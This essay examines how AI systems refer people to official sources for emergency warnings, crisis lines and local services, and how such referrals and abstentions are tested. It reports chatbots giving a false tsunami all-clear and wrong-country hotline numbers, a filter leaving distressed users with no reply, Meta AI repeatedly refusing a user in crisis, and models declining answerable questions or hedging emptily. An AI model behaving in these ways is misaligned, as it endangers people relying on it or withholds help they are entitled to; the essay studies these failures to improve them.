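A link to a closure notice shows a driver what the road department has announced, but not whether the department will let a resident through or whether the pharmacy on the far side has insulin in stock. Only staff at the department and the pharmacy know these things, so the system has to refer the user to them. This referral can range from naming an office to placing a call.

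### Four forms of deferral

| Form | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a body | "The ranger district decides when the trail reopens." | The user is in no hurry and mainly needs to know who decides |
| Giving a link or number | "Call the pharmacy on this number and ask whether it has the inhaler." | One office holds the answer, and the user has time to ask |
| Relaying a current message unchanged | The text of a flood warning, with its issuer and time | An authority has already told everyone in the area what to do |
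| Connecting the user to a person | A button that calls an ambulance, or a transfer to a crisis counsellor | Minutes matter, or the user may not manage the steps alone |

Finding a phone number, copying it and opening another page all take time, and some users give up at each step. The more urgent the case, the more of these steps the system should do for the user.

The right form of referral also depends on who holds the information. A tsunami warning centre has the same message for everyone on the coast, and thousands of callers would block its telephone lines, so the system should relay the message. But no public message lists a pharmacy's stock, so the only way to find out what it has is to ask the staff.

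Mental-health chatbots have used several of these forms. The review *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* describes Tess, which gave people in crisis the numbers of a suicide hotline, a text line and the U.S. emergency services, and encouraged them to end the chat and seek professional help. VickyBot also alerted its research team and gave users the locations of nearby hospitals. Connecting people this way works only if somebody is on duty to respond. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports on a chatbot supported by clinicians, but its users were employed, insured Americans, who can get care more easily than most people.

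### The Hawaii tsunami warning, July 2025

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. At 2:43 p.m. in Hawaii, the authorities issued a tsunami warning for the islands. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then told a user on X that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m., according to *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an SFGate story in The Star. The chatbot also said that no impacts had occurred and that "Hawaii is safe".

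None of this was true. The waves did not reach Hawaii until that evening, and the center kept its warning in place until after 10:30 p.m., more than seven hours after the supposed cancellation. Even then, it only downgraded the warning to an advisory, which still means people should stay out of the water and off the beach. The waves caused no major damage, but nobody could have known that at 3:23 p.m.

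Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. It therefore had access to the right information for at least some requests. SFGate reports that Grok cited sources incorrectly but doesn't identify them, so the cause of the error is unknown. If software had copied the center's current message into both replies, both users would have read the same information.

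People also complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. At least one critic had requested the summary by adding "+ai" to a search, so the complaints don't show how many ordinary searchers saw a wrong one. In a document from that May, Google had described "an even higher bar" for reliable sources on high-stakes questions. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told SFGate that Search updates quickly from fresh web content and now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. His quoted reply doesn't explain the errors, but the alert is a sensible remedy because it doesn't depend on a model's summary of web pages written at different hours.

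### Why a false all-clear weighs more than a needless alarm

Suppose a system can't tell whether a warning is still in force. Let q be the chance that it is, H the average harm if the system wrongly reports that the warning is over, and N the average harm if it wrongly reports that the warning continues. Reporting that it is over does less harm on average only if

q × H < (1 − q) × N

which can be rearranged as

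q < N / (N + H)

Suppose an unnecessary extra evening away from home costs a family $200. A false all-clear costs $10,000 on average, because most families who return too early come to no harm but a few drown. The system must then be at least 98 percent sure that the warning has ended before it says so, because the chance of a false all-clear has to stay below 200 / 10,200, or about 2 percent. At 95 percent, it should still repeat the warning, which would cost $190 on average, while announcing the end would cost $500.

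A chatbot that issues more warnings can protect fewer people, because needless alarms make people less willing to act on the next one. Suppose a system relays warnings for 95 percent of real dangers and 80 percent of its users act on them, so that it protects users in 76 percent of cases. If it adds its own warnings based on weak evidence, it might cover every danger. But if the share of users who act then falls from 80 percent to below 76 percent, it protects fewer people than before.

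These figures are assumed, and the real effect of false alarms on a chatbot's users is unknown. Still, the figures suggest that a system should need very strong evidence to declare an official warning over, but shouldn't use the same reasoning to invent warnings that no authority has issued. If every answer about a beach mentions a possible tsunami, users will soon skip that sentence.

### What an alert message contains

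Many weather and emergency services publish alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard format that software can read without interpreting prose. The same message can set off sirens and appear on phones, road signs and websites.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Status | Whether the alert is real, an exercise or a test |
| Message type | Usually a new alert, an update or a cancellation |
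| References | The earlier messages that this one updates or cancels |
| Sent | When the authority issued the message |
| Expires | When the information in the message runs out |
| Area | A description, often with a boundary on the map or area codes |
| Severity | Extreme, severe, moderate, minor or unknown |
| Instruction | What people should do |

Separate fields give the urgency and the certainty. A message can list the severity as "extreme" and the certainty as only "possible", and the system should report both. If it averages them into "a moderate risk", the user won't know how bad the event could be or how likely it is.

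The expiry time is when the information in the message lapses, but the danger may last longer. The service often issues an update before the message expires. If the event has an expected end, the U.S. National Weather Service gives it in a separate field.

### Relaying an alert without inferring its end

Take an invented flood warning for Alder County on Saturday 14 November 2026.

| Time | Message | What a chatbot can report |
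|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | Alert for Mill Creek, expires 8 p.m. | A warning is in force for Mill Creek |
| 5:30 p.m. | Update that adds Pine Flat, expires 11 p.m. | The warning now covers both places |
| 11:00 p.m. | None | The last message has expired, and the current status is unknown |
| 11:20 p.m. | Cancellation of the 5:30 message | The service ended the warning at 11:20 p.m. |

The risky period is the 20 minutes after 11 p.m. A feed of active alerts usually drops a message when it expires or when the service cancels it. A system that checks only the current list can't distinguish the two cases, and may tell a family at 11:05 that they can drive home. To distinguish them, the software has to save the identifier of each alert it receives and look for a cancellation that refers to it.

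A developer could have ordinary software handle an alert in this order:

1. Fetch the messages from the responsible authority's own feed and discard tests and exercises.
2. Check whether the user's destination lies inside the area.
3. Follow the references to the latest version of each alert.
4. Show the issuer, the issue and expiry times, and the instruction in the authority's own words.
5. Report that a warning has ended only if a message from the authority ends it for that area, and no other alert there is still active.
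6. If the feed doesn't load, or the last message has expired without a replacement, report the status as unknown and repeat the last instruction.

Step 5 includes a second check because a service may cancel a warning and replace it with a lesser alert, much as the tsunami center moved Hawaii from a warning to an advisory. A service may also cancel a message that contained a mistake and then send a corrected one. In both cases, saying only that "the warning has been cancelled" would be accurate but misleading.

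The system should copy the instruction rather than summarise it, because a summary can leave out a condition. If the authority tells people to go to at least the fourth floor of a tall concrete building, a summary such as "Go upstairs" could send someone to the second floor of a wooden house. Users who don't read the language of the alert still need a translation. CAP lets an authority include several languages in one message, and if the user's language is missing, the system can show its own translation next to the original.

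Even software that relays alerts without error can miss a hazard. On the day of the tsunami, a check of the feed at 2:40 p.m. would have found no warning, because the warning came at 2:43, so each reply needs to state when the feed was checked. Many closures and water notices never appear in a CAP feed. An empty feed is therefore no evidence that a trail is open or that tap water is safe.

Agencies' terms for reusing their text already cover part of this. The National Weather Service, which the tsunami center belongs to, lets anyone use its public information but not alter it and present the result as official. This applies to chatbots as well as newspapers. To help software find the right issuer, the World Meteorological Organization keeps a register of the bodies that countries have authorised to issue alerts.

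In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) calls on social media platforms to put official alerts at the top of relevant searches and timelines during an emergency. He also wants authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning, with a digital signature that proves where it came from. This is one writer's opinion, not an agency's request, but the second proposal would help chatbots in particular, because they can safely tell people that a danger has ended only if somebody announces it.

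### Emergency and crisis numbers

Emergency numbers are among the easiest local facts to get right because there are few of them, they rarely change, and they cover whole countries. For example, 112 works throughout the European Union, 911 in the United States and Canada, and 000 in Australia. Numbers for suicide crisis lines change more often. Chatbots have nevertheless given many users numbers for another country.

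Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* describes a test that a reporter for The Verge ran in London in late 2025. He told several chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave British numbers at once, and they gave suitable numbers for other countries when he used a VPN. Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI repeatedly declined to help, then offered resources in Florida when he left out self-harm. Replika, a companion app, ignored what he had said and asked how he had come up with its name.

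The test involved one reporter and one prompt, and some of the products changed soon afterwards. Meta said it had fixed a technical error, and its chatbot gave local resources when Hart tried again. The test still shows that a missing location wasn't always the problem. Meta AI and Claude could both identify Hart's location when he asked them directly, but they had not used it to choose the number.

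Researchers including Wojciech Pichowicz of Wroclaw Medical University found the same fault in a larger test of 29 chatbots. Scienceline reports that 23 suggested emergency care, and that 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right emergency number even after the researchers had entered a location. The chatbots in Hart's test did better once he told them he was in Britain, but he tested fewer of them and used a different prompt.

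A model that writes a telephone number from stored knowledge can also get the digits wrong. When Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, many of the hotline numbers it gave were wrong, and some had too many or too few digits. A developer can avoid this by keeping a list of numbers by country, having someone call them regularly to check them, and letting software insert the right one so that the model never has to produce the digits.

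When the system doesn't know a person's country, the experts Hart interviewed would ask for it before giving a number, because a wrong number can leave someone in distress feeling more hopeless. For chest pain or a fire, waiting for the answer could be worse, so the system can tell the person to call the local emergency number immediately and ask for the country in the same reply. This doesn't delay anyone who knows the number, and it avoids giving them another country's number as their own.

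### Whether people in crisis get a route to help

Giving the right number is only part of a referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models handled 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and decided what a good reply to each conversation should contain, such as recognising the crisis or naming a particular service. Three models, including at least one of the 25, judged the replies. Their verdicts agreed well with clinicians' verdicts on a sample of 75 conversations.

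The models recognised crises better than they acted on them. In 35.3 percent of the cases where a model met every requirement for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one of the specified sources of help or safety steps. The rate was 15.9 percent for the best model and 69.6 percent for the worst. On average, the models scored little better when people were already harming themselves (71.9 percent) than when they were planning to (70.0 percent).

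The 35.3 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Rein and colleagues had a language model classify 200 of these cases, and one of the researchers independently classified a subset and settled disagreements. Of the 200, 94.5 percent offered some route to human help and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic referrals. But in 21 percent of the longer conversations, the model being tested had mentioned a route to help earlier and left it out of its last reply. Someone in distress may not scroll back to find it, so the system should repeat the phone number as long as the danger lasts.

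One model gave no reply in 7.5 percent of the conversations. The rate was 34.2 percent in conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8 percent in those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter that reacts to the wrong signal. A test that counts only harmful replies would score each empty reply as a success.

The requirements assume American services, so a high score doesn't show that a model gives the right phone number in Poland. Tests about suicide also don't show how reliably a chatbot tells someone with signs of a stroke to go to hospital, because recognising a stroke from a few typed words is a different task.

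The form of the referral also matters. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a telephone number in a suicidal crisis. Claude and a Character.ai chatbot did so two messages after the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, and neither number was a tappable link. A list of fifteen organisations leaves a person in distress to work out which one to contact. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist quoted by Hart, recommends a few local options with direct links to call, text or chat.

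### Clinics, outbreaks and medicines

For less urgent health questions, the system mainly needs to work out who knows the answer. Whether a clinic accepts new patients can change within a day, and its receptionist knows before its website is updated. The system can find three clinics that offer the right treatment, give their numbers and suggest what to ask: "Are you taking new patients with my insurance, and when is the first appointment?" Otherwise, the user might call a clinic, hear that it is open and only later find out that it can't see them.

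The local or national health authority usually tracks outbreaks. It receives reports from doctors and laboratories and may publish a count once a week, so the latest figure describes earlier infections. A system asked whether measles is spreading in a town should give the date of the last report and relay the authority's advice on vaccination. It shouldn't conclude from a report of no cases that there are none. Someone who has a fever and a rash should call the clinic before going, so staff can keep them away from other patients.

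A local pharmacy may have a medicine that is scarce nationally, or be sold out of one that is plentiful. A national shortage list can help someone decide whether to start calling pharmacies early, but a pharmacist can confirm the stock, set a packet aside and suggest whom to ask about a substitute. If someone with type 1 diabetes has run out of insulin, the system shouldn't send them from pharmacy to pharmacy. It should begin its reply by saying that they need urgent medical care.

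### How people rate a refusal

When a system refers people elsewhere, it often declines to answer their original question, and people dislike that. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to each rate 18 prepared answers to general questions about subjects such as health, law and geography. Some answers were correct and some were false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 were refusals, given either alone or with a reason, such as not having found enough relevant information. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

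| Refusals | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but the small gain in the groups with four refusals was not statistically significant. Seeing refusals didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

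The same participants disliked the refusals they received, but when asked in general terms, they largely agreed that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information (an average of 4.1 out of 5). Their overall ratings of the system were also about the same in all groups, so a developer might lose less goodwill by refusing than the ratings of individual replies suggest.

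The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show whether someone who gets a refusal then calls the ranger station, rewords the question or asks another chatbot. The refusals also contained no referral. "I can't see tonight's river level, but the duty ranger can, at this number" gives the user a next step, which "I'm unable to answer that question" does not. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred refusals that redirected them or gave more information, but they did not test this themselves.

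Developers also train models on people's preferences between replies, and Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn that guessing is rewarded more than admitting ignorance. For a question about a causeway or a flood, the developer would have to reward a good referral separately, for instance by having raters find out what the conditions actually were before they score the reply.

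### When a referral fails

The office an AI system refers someone to may be closed. The phone number of a ranger station that opens on Monday is little help to a hiker who asks on Saturday evening about a Sunday walk. Software can check the opening hours against the local time and look for a source that is available, such as a visitor centre or a recorded conditions line. If there is none, the reply should say what to assume until Monday, for example that the creek is too high to cross.

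The official information an AI system gives may itself be old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT consistently gave an older American crisis number instead of 988 in a study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND. The older number still works, according to the list of services at the end of Hart's article, so this did less harm than it might have. Other offices, however, disconnect their old lines. For current conditions, a telephone call has an advantage over an official page because the person who answers can check them.

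Authorities can appear to disagree when they are answering different questions. In the United States, the weather service issues flood warnings, but local officials usually order evacuations and decide when residents may return. If the flood warning has ended but the evacuation order has not, both can be correct, and residents still have to stay away. The system should name the body responsible for each decision. If two bodies contradict each other about the same thing, it is safer for the system to recommend the stricter instruction and tell the user about the conflict.

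Some people can't reach the help they are referred to. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* notes that the US shortage of mental-health clinicians is particularly serious in the areas with the highest burden of suicide. A review, *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, adds that commercial chatbots that offer instant contact with a professional usually charge for it. Other people don't want to talk to a human, a difficulty that Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists after a March 2026 workshop with companies and clinicians. A text line may suit someone who can't or won't speak. Some authors cited in the review suggest letting users store a trusted relative's contact details in advance. The system shouldn't end the conversation just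 because it has given a number.

The most serious objection to referrals is that a company can use them to avoid dealing with a problem. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) cites research showing that the 988 helpline reduces immediate risk, but that referrals from search results do little to get people to use it. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and, in the same reply, supply the harmful material they asked for; adding a hotline number doesn't make such a reply safe.

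The evidence about 988 suggests improving how people reach the helpline rather than abandoning referrals. A referral that only protects the company is fairly easy to recognise, because it replaces something the system could have done. For example, "Please consult the relevant authorities" is evasive if the system has already found the flood warning and could have shown it. But if the only missing fact is whether a shelter has a free bed tonight, giving the shelter's number is the best available answer.

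### Advice that can't wait for the call

A referral takes time even when it works, and the user may be in danger in the meantime. The reply should therefore start with any advice that is safe to follow whatever the official source says.

| Situation | Advice to give before the referral |
|---|---|
| Strong or long shaking on the coast | Go to high ground or inland now, without waiting for an official warning |
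| Water over a road or causeway | Don't drive or wade into it |
| Tap water that may be contaminated | Use bottled water until the utility explains the problem, because boiling doesn't remove chemicals |
| Chest pain or signs of a stroke | Call an ambulance, and don't drive yourself |
| Thoughts of suicide | Move away from anything you could use to hurt yourself, and stay with someone you trust |

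A clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that in a crisis, a chatbot should offer to connect the user with 988 and share steps that may lower their stress while they wait for an answer. She also wants it to urge human contact more insistently as the user's distress increases.

For the Alder County flood, a reply at 11:05 p.m. to someone who wants to drive home might read:

> Don't drive across Mill Creek tonight. The weather service's last flood warning expired at 11 p.m., but I haven't found a notice saying the danger has passed. You can tap here to call the county's emergency desk, which is open all night and can tell you whether the bridge is safe. If water is rising around you, get to higher ground and call 911.

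If the desk doesn't answer, the driver still knows to stay where they are.

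## How to test whether a system signals its limits

A developer has to test a system with many questions under controlled conditions, because one good reply about Mill Creek doesn't show how the system will answer when the alert feed is down or when someone asks about a town that few people have written about. The developer then has to sort the replies by how they would affect someone who relied on them.

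### Questions that differ in one respect at a time

A test should keep the wording of each question the same and change only the place. If it asks about museums in large cities and floods in small towns, a lower score for the towns could be due to the subject rather than the place. The four questions below also differ in how fast the answer changes and how much harm a wrong answer does.

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
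|---|---|---|
| Stable for years | Which road is the filling station on? | Which number do I call for an ambulance? |
| Can change within hours | Is the filling station open now? | Is the flood warning still in force? |

Asking all four in 25 large cities, 25 small towns and 25 remote areas gives 300 questions.

The flood questions should include places where the warning has already ended, because otherwise a system that always warns people would get full marks. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) used 117 test cases built from real U.S. weather alerts and included 32 places with no alert. Given the alert data and a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported some danger for 28 of those 32 places, though it called the danger minor in 27 of them. It reported danger for 10 after Fadurudeen added an instruction to say plainly when there were no alerts.

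### Recording the true answer

The tester needs to get the answer from the responsible body at the time the system is asked, using the weather service's feed for a flood warning or asking the staff about opening hours. Checking the next morning is too late. The tester can record the answer just before and just after the system replies, and drop the question if the two differ. Nobody should call an emergency line just to check an answer.

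Gaps in the record can skew the test. The feed Fadurudeen used lists active alerts, so an alert is lost unless someone saves it while it is active. The computer collecting the alerts was asleep for 77 percent of the 97-hour collection period, so the set probably lacks many short warnings, such as those for flash floods and tornadoes. An early version of the set also contained ten tsunami warnings that were all test messages.

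A developer who has saved the alerts and pages can test another system later on exactly the same cases. This doesn't work for commercial chatbots that run their own live searches, so the tester has to question all of them within the same few minutes.

### Lookup on, off and failing

Testers should run each question in three modes. With lookup on, the system works as it does for users. With lookup off, the replies show what the system can answer from stored knowledge and whether it discloses that it checked nothing. In the third mode, the test software makes the lookup fail by returning an error, an empty page or yesterday's copy. An error message indicates that something went wrong, but an empty page may not.

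In Fadurudeen's tests, a model without alert data gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 replies about places under an alert (37.7 percent), describing calm conditions or no immediate threat. Fadurudeen then told the model to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts and to point people to official sources. Twelve replies disclosed this, but 31 of the 69 (44.9 percent) still gave false reassurance. The rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. When the model received the alerts, none of 135 replies under two prompts gave false reassurance.

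Fadurudeen also cites a test by Zhu and colleagues in which the tools failed visibly. In that test, an instruction to be transparent cut false claims of success from 22.8 to 9.3 percent. Such instructions may therefore work better when the failure is visible to the model, although the two tests differ in other ways.

The finished system's rate of zero is less certain than the gap between the modes, because Fadurudeen built the system and sorted all the replies alone, using categories written after a first pass. The new categories lowered that rate from 9.1 percent to zero.

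A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Asking 300 questions three times in each of three modes produces 2,700 replies per system. The repeats show how consistent a system's answers are, but they don't replace additional questions.

### The outcomes to count

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct and dated | "Yes. The weather service extended the warning at 5:30 p.m., and it runs until 11 p.m." |
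| Correct but undated | "Yes, the warning is still in force." |
| Specific caveat with a usable referral | "I couldn't open the alert feed. Stay off the bridge and call the county's emergency desk at this number." |
| Empty hedge | "Conditions can change, so check official sources." |
| Needless caveat on a stable fact | "The ambulance number is 911, but this may have changed." |
| Outdated answer stated as current | "The filling station is open until 10 p.m.", when it now closes at 8 |
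| False all-clear | "The warning has ended", when it has not |
| Other error | A needless alarm or an invented address |

A plain correct answer about a stable fact belongs in the first row, because the reader doesn't need a date for it. A referral counts as usable only if the tester has confirmed that the phone number works and that somebody answers at that hour.

A reply that fits two rows should count as the more harmful one. For example, "I can't see live alerts, but the evening looks calm" is a false all-clear despite its caveat. Fadurudeen counted any reply that mentioned the gap as a disclosure, even if it also reassured the user, so the 44.9 percent may be too low.

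"I found no warning" and "there is no warning" also belong in different rows if the lookup failed. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, similarly distinguishes abstaining from denying the question's premise. The proportions of these two responses differ between model families.

Software that looks for set phrases sorts replies poorly. Fadurudeen found 57 cases of false reassurance by hand, none of which stated outright that no alert existed. A phrase-matching program caught only 4 of them and wrongly flagged 17 other replies. The program's results suggested that the disclosure instruction had cut false reassurance from 21.7 to 5.8 percent. Two people should independently sort a sample, without knowing which system wrote each reply, before a developer trusts a program or a judge model with the rest.

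### Three systems and 300 questions

Suppose three systems each answer the 300 questions once with lookup on. Half the questions are about stable facts. Of the 75 flood questions, 50 are about a warning still in force.

| Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and dated | 177 | 183 | 0 |
| Correct but undated | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Specific caveat with a usable referral | 15 | 60 | 0 |
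| Empty hedge | 6 | 15 | 150 |
| Needless caveat on a stable fact | 3 | 15 | 150 |
| Outdated answer stated as current | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| False all-clear | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other error | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Replies with needless caveats count as correct because they still contain the right answer, so accuracy is 80 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 50 percent for C. A scores highest, but this measure counts a false all-clear, an outdated closing time and a useful referral equally as not correct. A gave outdated answers to 16 percent of the 150 questions about changing facts, compared with 3 percent for B. A's six false all-clears are 2 percent of all its replies, but the rate that matters to someone in a flood is their share of its replies about warnings in force, which is 12 percent.

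Real models differ in a similar way. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56 percent of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 55 percent. They scored 16 and 33, respectively, on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so they must have answered roughly 40 percent and 22 percent of the questions incorrectly.

System C never gives a false all-clear, but it is useless because it gives the same hedge whenever a fact can change, so users have to find everything out themselves. One of Fadurudeen's prompts had a similar result. Asked only how to prepare in a given place, the model responded in all 69 alert cases by asking what the user was preparing for. It therefore had a false reassurance rate of zero, even though it gave no warnings.

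A test can detect whether a system declines too often only if it includes questions that the system should answer. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes to land seen in satellite images, contains 12 questions without enough evidence for an answer. Across three runs of each question, GPT-6 Astra declined all 36 times and Claude Opus 5.5 declined 35 times. On answerable questions about recognising what an image shows, Astra declined in 38.8 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.2 percent. Astra also abstained on 63.0 percent of the multiple-choice questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) when the right answer was among the options, and removing that answer raised the share by only 11.1 percentage points.

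### How harm weights change the ranking

To combine the outcomes into one score, a developer has to decide how bad each one is. Suppose a correct, dated answer costs 0 points. An undated answer or a needless caveat costs 1, a specific caveat 3 (because the user has to make a call), an empty hedge 4, and an outdated answer or other error 5. Let W be the cost of a false all-clear. The totals are then

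A: 297 + 6W

B: 337 + W

C: 750

The lowest total is best. If a false all-clear is no worse than any other error (W = 5), A does best, with 327 points against 342 for B. A and B are equal at W = 8. At W = 100, B has 437 points, C has 750 and A has 897.

If a false all-clear costs $10,000 and a wasted trip costs $50, the same ratio gives W = 1,000. At that weight C scores better, because B's single false all-clear raises its total to 1,337. That result is wrong because the weights treat an empty hedge as almost harmless even during a flood. Suppose one in ten readers who get an empty hedge about a live warning drives home anyway. Each of these hedges then adds 100 points instead of 4. C gave 50 of them, so its total rises to 5,550. If 5 of B's 15 hedges were about live warnings, B's total rises to only 1,817.

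The weights matter even more if the developer also uses them in training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded a small program with 1 point for solving a maze, nothing for an error, and a fixed amount for retreating to a safe square. With standard training methods and a reward of 0.3 or more for retreating, the program soon stopped trying to solve the maze. The researchers' method avoided this. On competition mathematics, it cut a language model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the share of problems solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

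### What zero false all-clears proves

Suppose a system has a true false all-clear rate of p. The chance that it gives none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system wrongly says that a danger is over at a rate p, the chance that it makes no such error in n independent test questions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, after a test with no errors. For n = 300, that rate is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. A quick approximation is 3 / n. If 10,000 people ask a system that made no errors in 300 questions about live warnings, it could still wrongly tell about 100 of them that the danger is over.

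Each of the 300 trials must be a case where the system could give a false all-clear. The invented test has 300 questions but only 50 warnings in force, so even if the system gave no false all-clears, its true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent. Asking about 100 warnings three times each, or about 300 villages under the same storm, doesn't produce 300 independent trials. Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases, for example, came from only 59 separate events.

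Small tests can be badly misleading. In a pilot with 16 cases, Fadurudeen found no false reassurance under the disclosure instruction, so the instruction seemed to solve the problem completely. In the full test, 31 of 69 replies contained false reassurance. Even the gap between A and B, six false all-clears against one in 50 cases each, is weak evidence that the systems differ. If both had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would occur about 11 percent of the time.

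### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest existing test of whether models know when not to answer. It has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 collections. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some have answers that changed after the models' training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less often on average.

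Pan, Zhao and colleagues ran the benchmark on three newer models in *TIAR* (2026). The table gives their results in percent, as listed in Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*.

| Model | Abstained when the answer was outdated | Accuracy in the same collection | Abstained when nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 100 |
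| GPT-5.2 | 35.7 | 70.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6 | 81.8 | 82.6 |

All three models abstained much more reliably when nobody knows the answer than when their own answer was out of date, and the most accurate model abstained least on outdated questions. The sample included only 56 outdated questions, and developers have since released newer models.

AbstentionBench counts any caveat as abstention, so "check official sources" scores as well as a dated caveat with the ranger's telephone number. It doesn't test whether a referral works. Its place-dependent questions, which come from Zhang and Choi's collection, can show whether a model detects that a question omits the place, but not whether it has less information about a village than about Chicago.

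### LiveNewsBench

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests the opposite skill, finding a recent answer. A language model writes questions from several news articles about the same event, and a person checks a subset of 200. In the first release, the test questions concern events from November and December 2025. Models answered 3.5 to 21.5 percent of the questions correctly without internet access, and 11 to 90 percent with search.

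The search software made a large difference to the scores, as it did in Hu and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.2 scored 74 percent with the researchers' search program and 90 percent with OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 percent with the researchers' program but only 40 percent with Anthropic's. A developer should therefore test the finished product.

The benchmark takes its events from Wikipedia's list of major world news, so its results don't show how well systems handle questions about small places. It also leaves out questions whose answers may change, which keeps the answer key valid but excludes questions about flood warnings and opening hours. It scores only accuracy, so a system gets no credit for an honest caveat. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's two scores give credit for a sound decision to search, but they don't assess referrals.

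### Tests of local services and emergencies

Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to local questions. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Average accuracy for ten models with search fell from 65.6 percent on federal questions to 56.7 percent on local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 22.5 percentage points, while GPT-5.4's rose by 1.9. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7 percent on a sample of 150 questions.

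Liu and colleagues also found that, on average, 34.5 percent of errors came from answering without a search and 37.6 percent from a search that missed the right page. But CIVI compares levels of government instead of sizes of place, so a question about San Francisco counts as local. Most of its subjects, such as fees and eligibility rules, change slowly. A model also has to select exactly the right options, so a good referral gets no credit.

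*HoosierHelp* (2026) tests referral, using 240 cases in which a simulated user needs a social service. The seven models often chose the right service but searched for it without including some of the user's requirements, and those requirements can affect whether the person is eligible or the service is available. A match with the test's answer list doesn't show that the service had room that day.

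*AI4Fire* (2026) tests models on wildfire tasks with and without added information. The added information contained the answer in some tasks and made forecasts worse in others. Fadurudeen's test is closest to the design described here because it compares replies about emergency warnings with the official record, but it doesn't check whether a referral reaches anyone.

### How a test ages

A published test gets easier as newer models learn its answers. Zhang and colleagues found that without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74.3 percent of FreshQA, the source of AbstentionBench's outdated questions, but only 20.5 percent of LiveNewsBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* now lists an earlier weekly news quiz as saturated, meaning the quiz no longer separates good models from better ones.

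The labels can also become wrong. AbstentionBench treats a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest knowledge cutoff among the models tested. A newer model may have learned the new answer in training. If Pan and colleagues kept the original labels, some of Gemini 3's apparent failures to abstain could be correct answers. Hu and colleagues' questions about fast-changing facts need an updated answer key for every run.

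LiveNewsBench reports plans to replace its questions every quarter and estimates that its first release cost $700 to build. A human reviewer still rejected about 15 percent of the questions that had passed the automated checks. A local test takes more work because someone has to get the true answers from hundreds of offices. The tester can reduce this work by using official feeds for warnings and calling offices only about facts that no feed covers.

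In each round, the tester should use some new places and keep some questions private so developers can't train on them. The tester should also rerun a saved set of old questions under the same scoring rules. If scores fall on the new questions but not on the saved ones, the new questions are probably harder.

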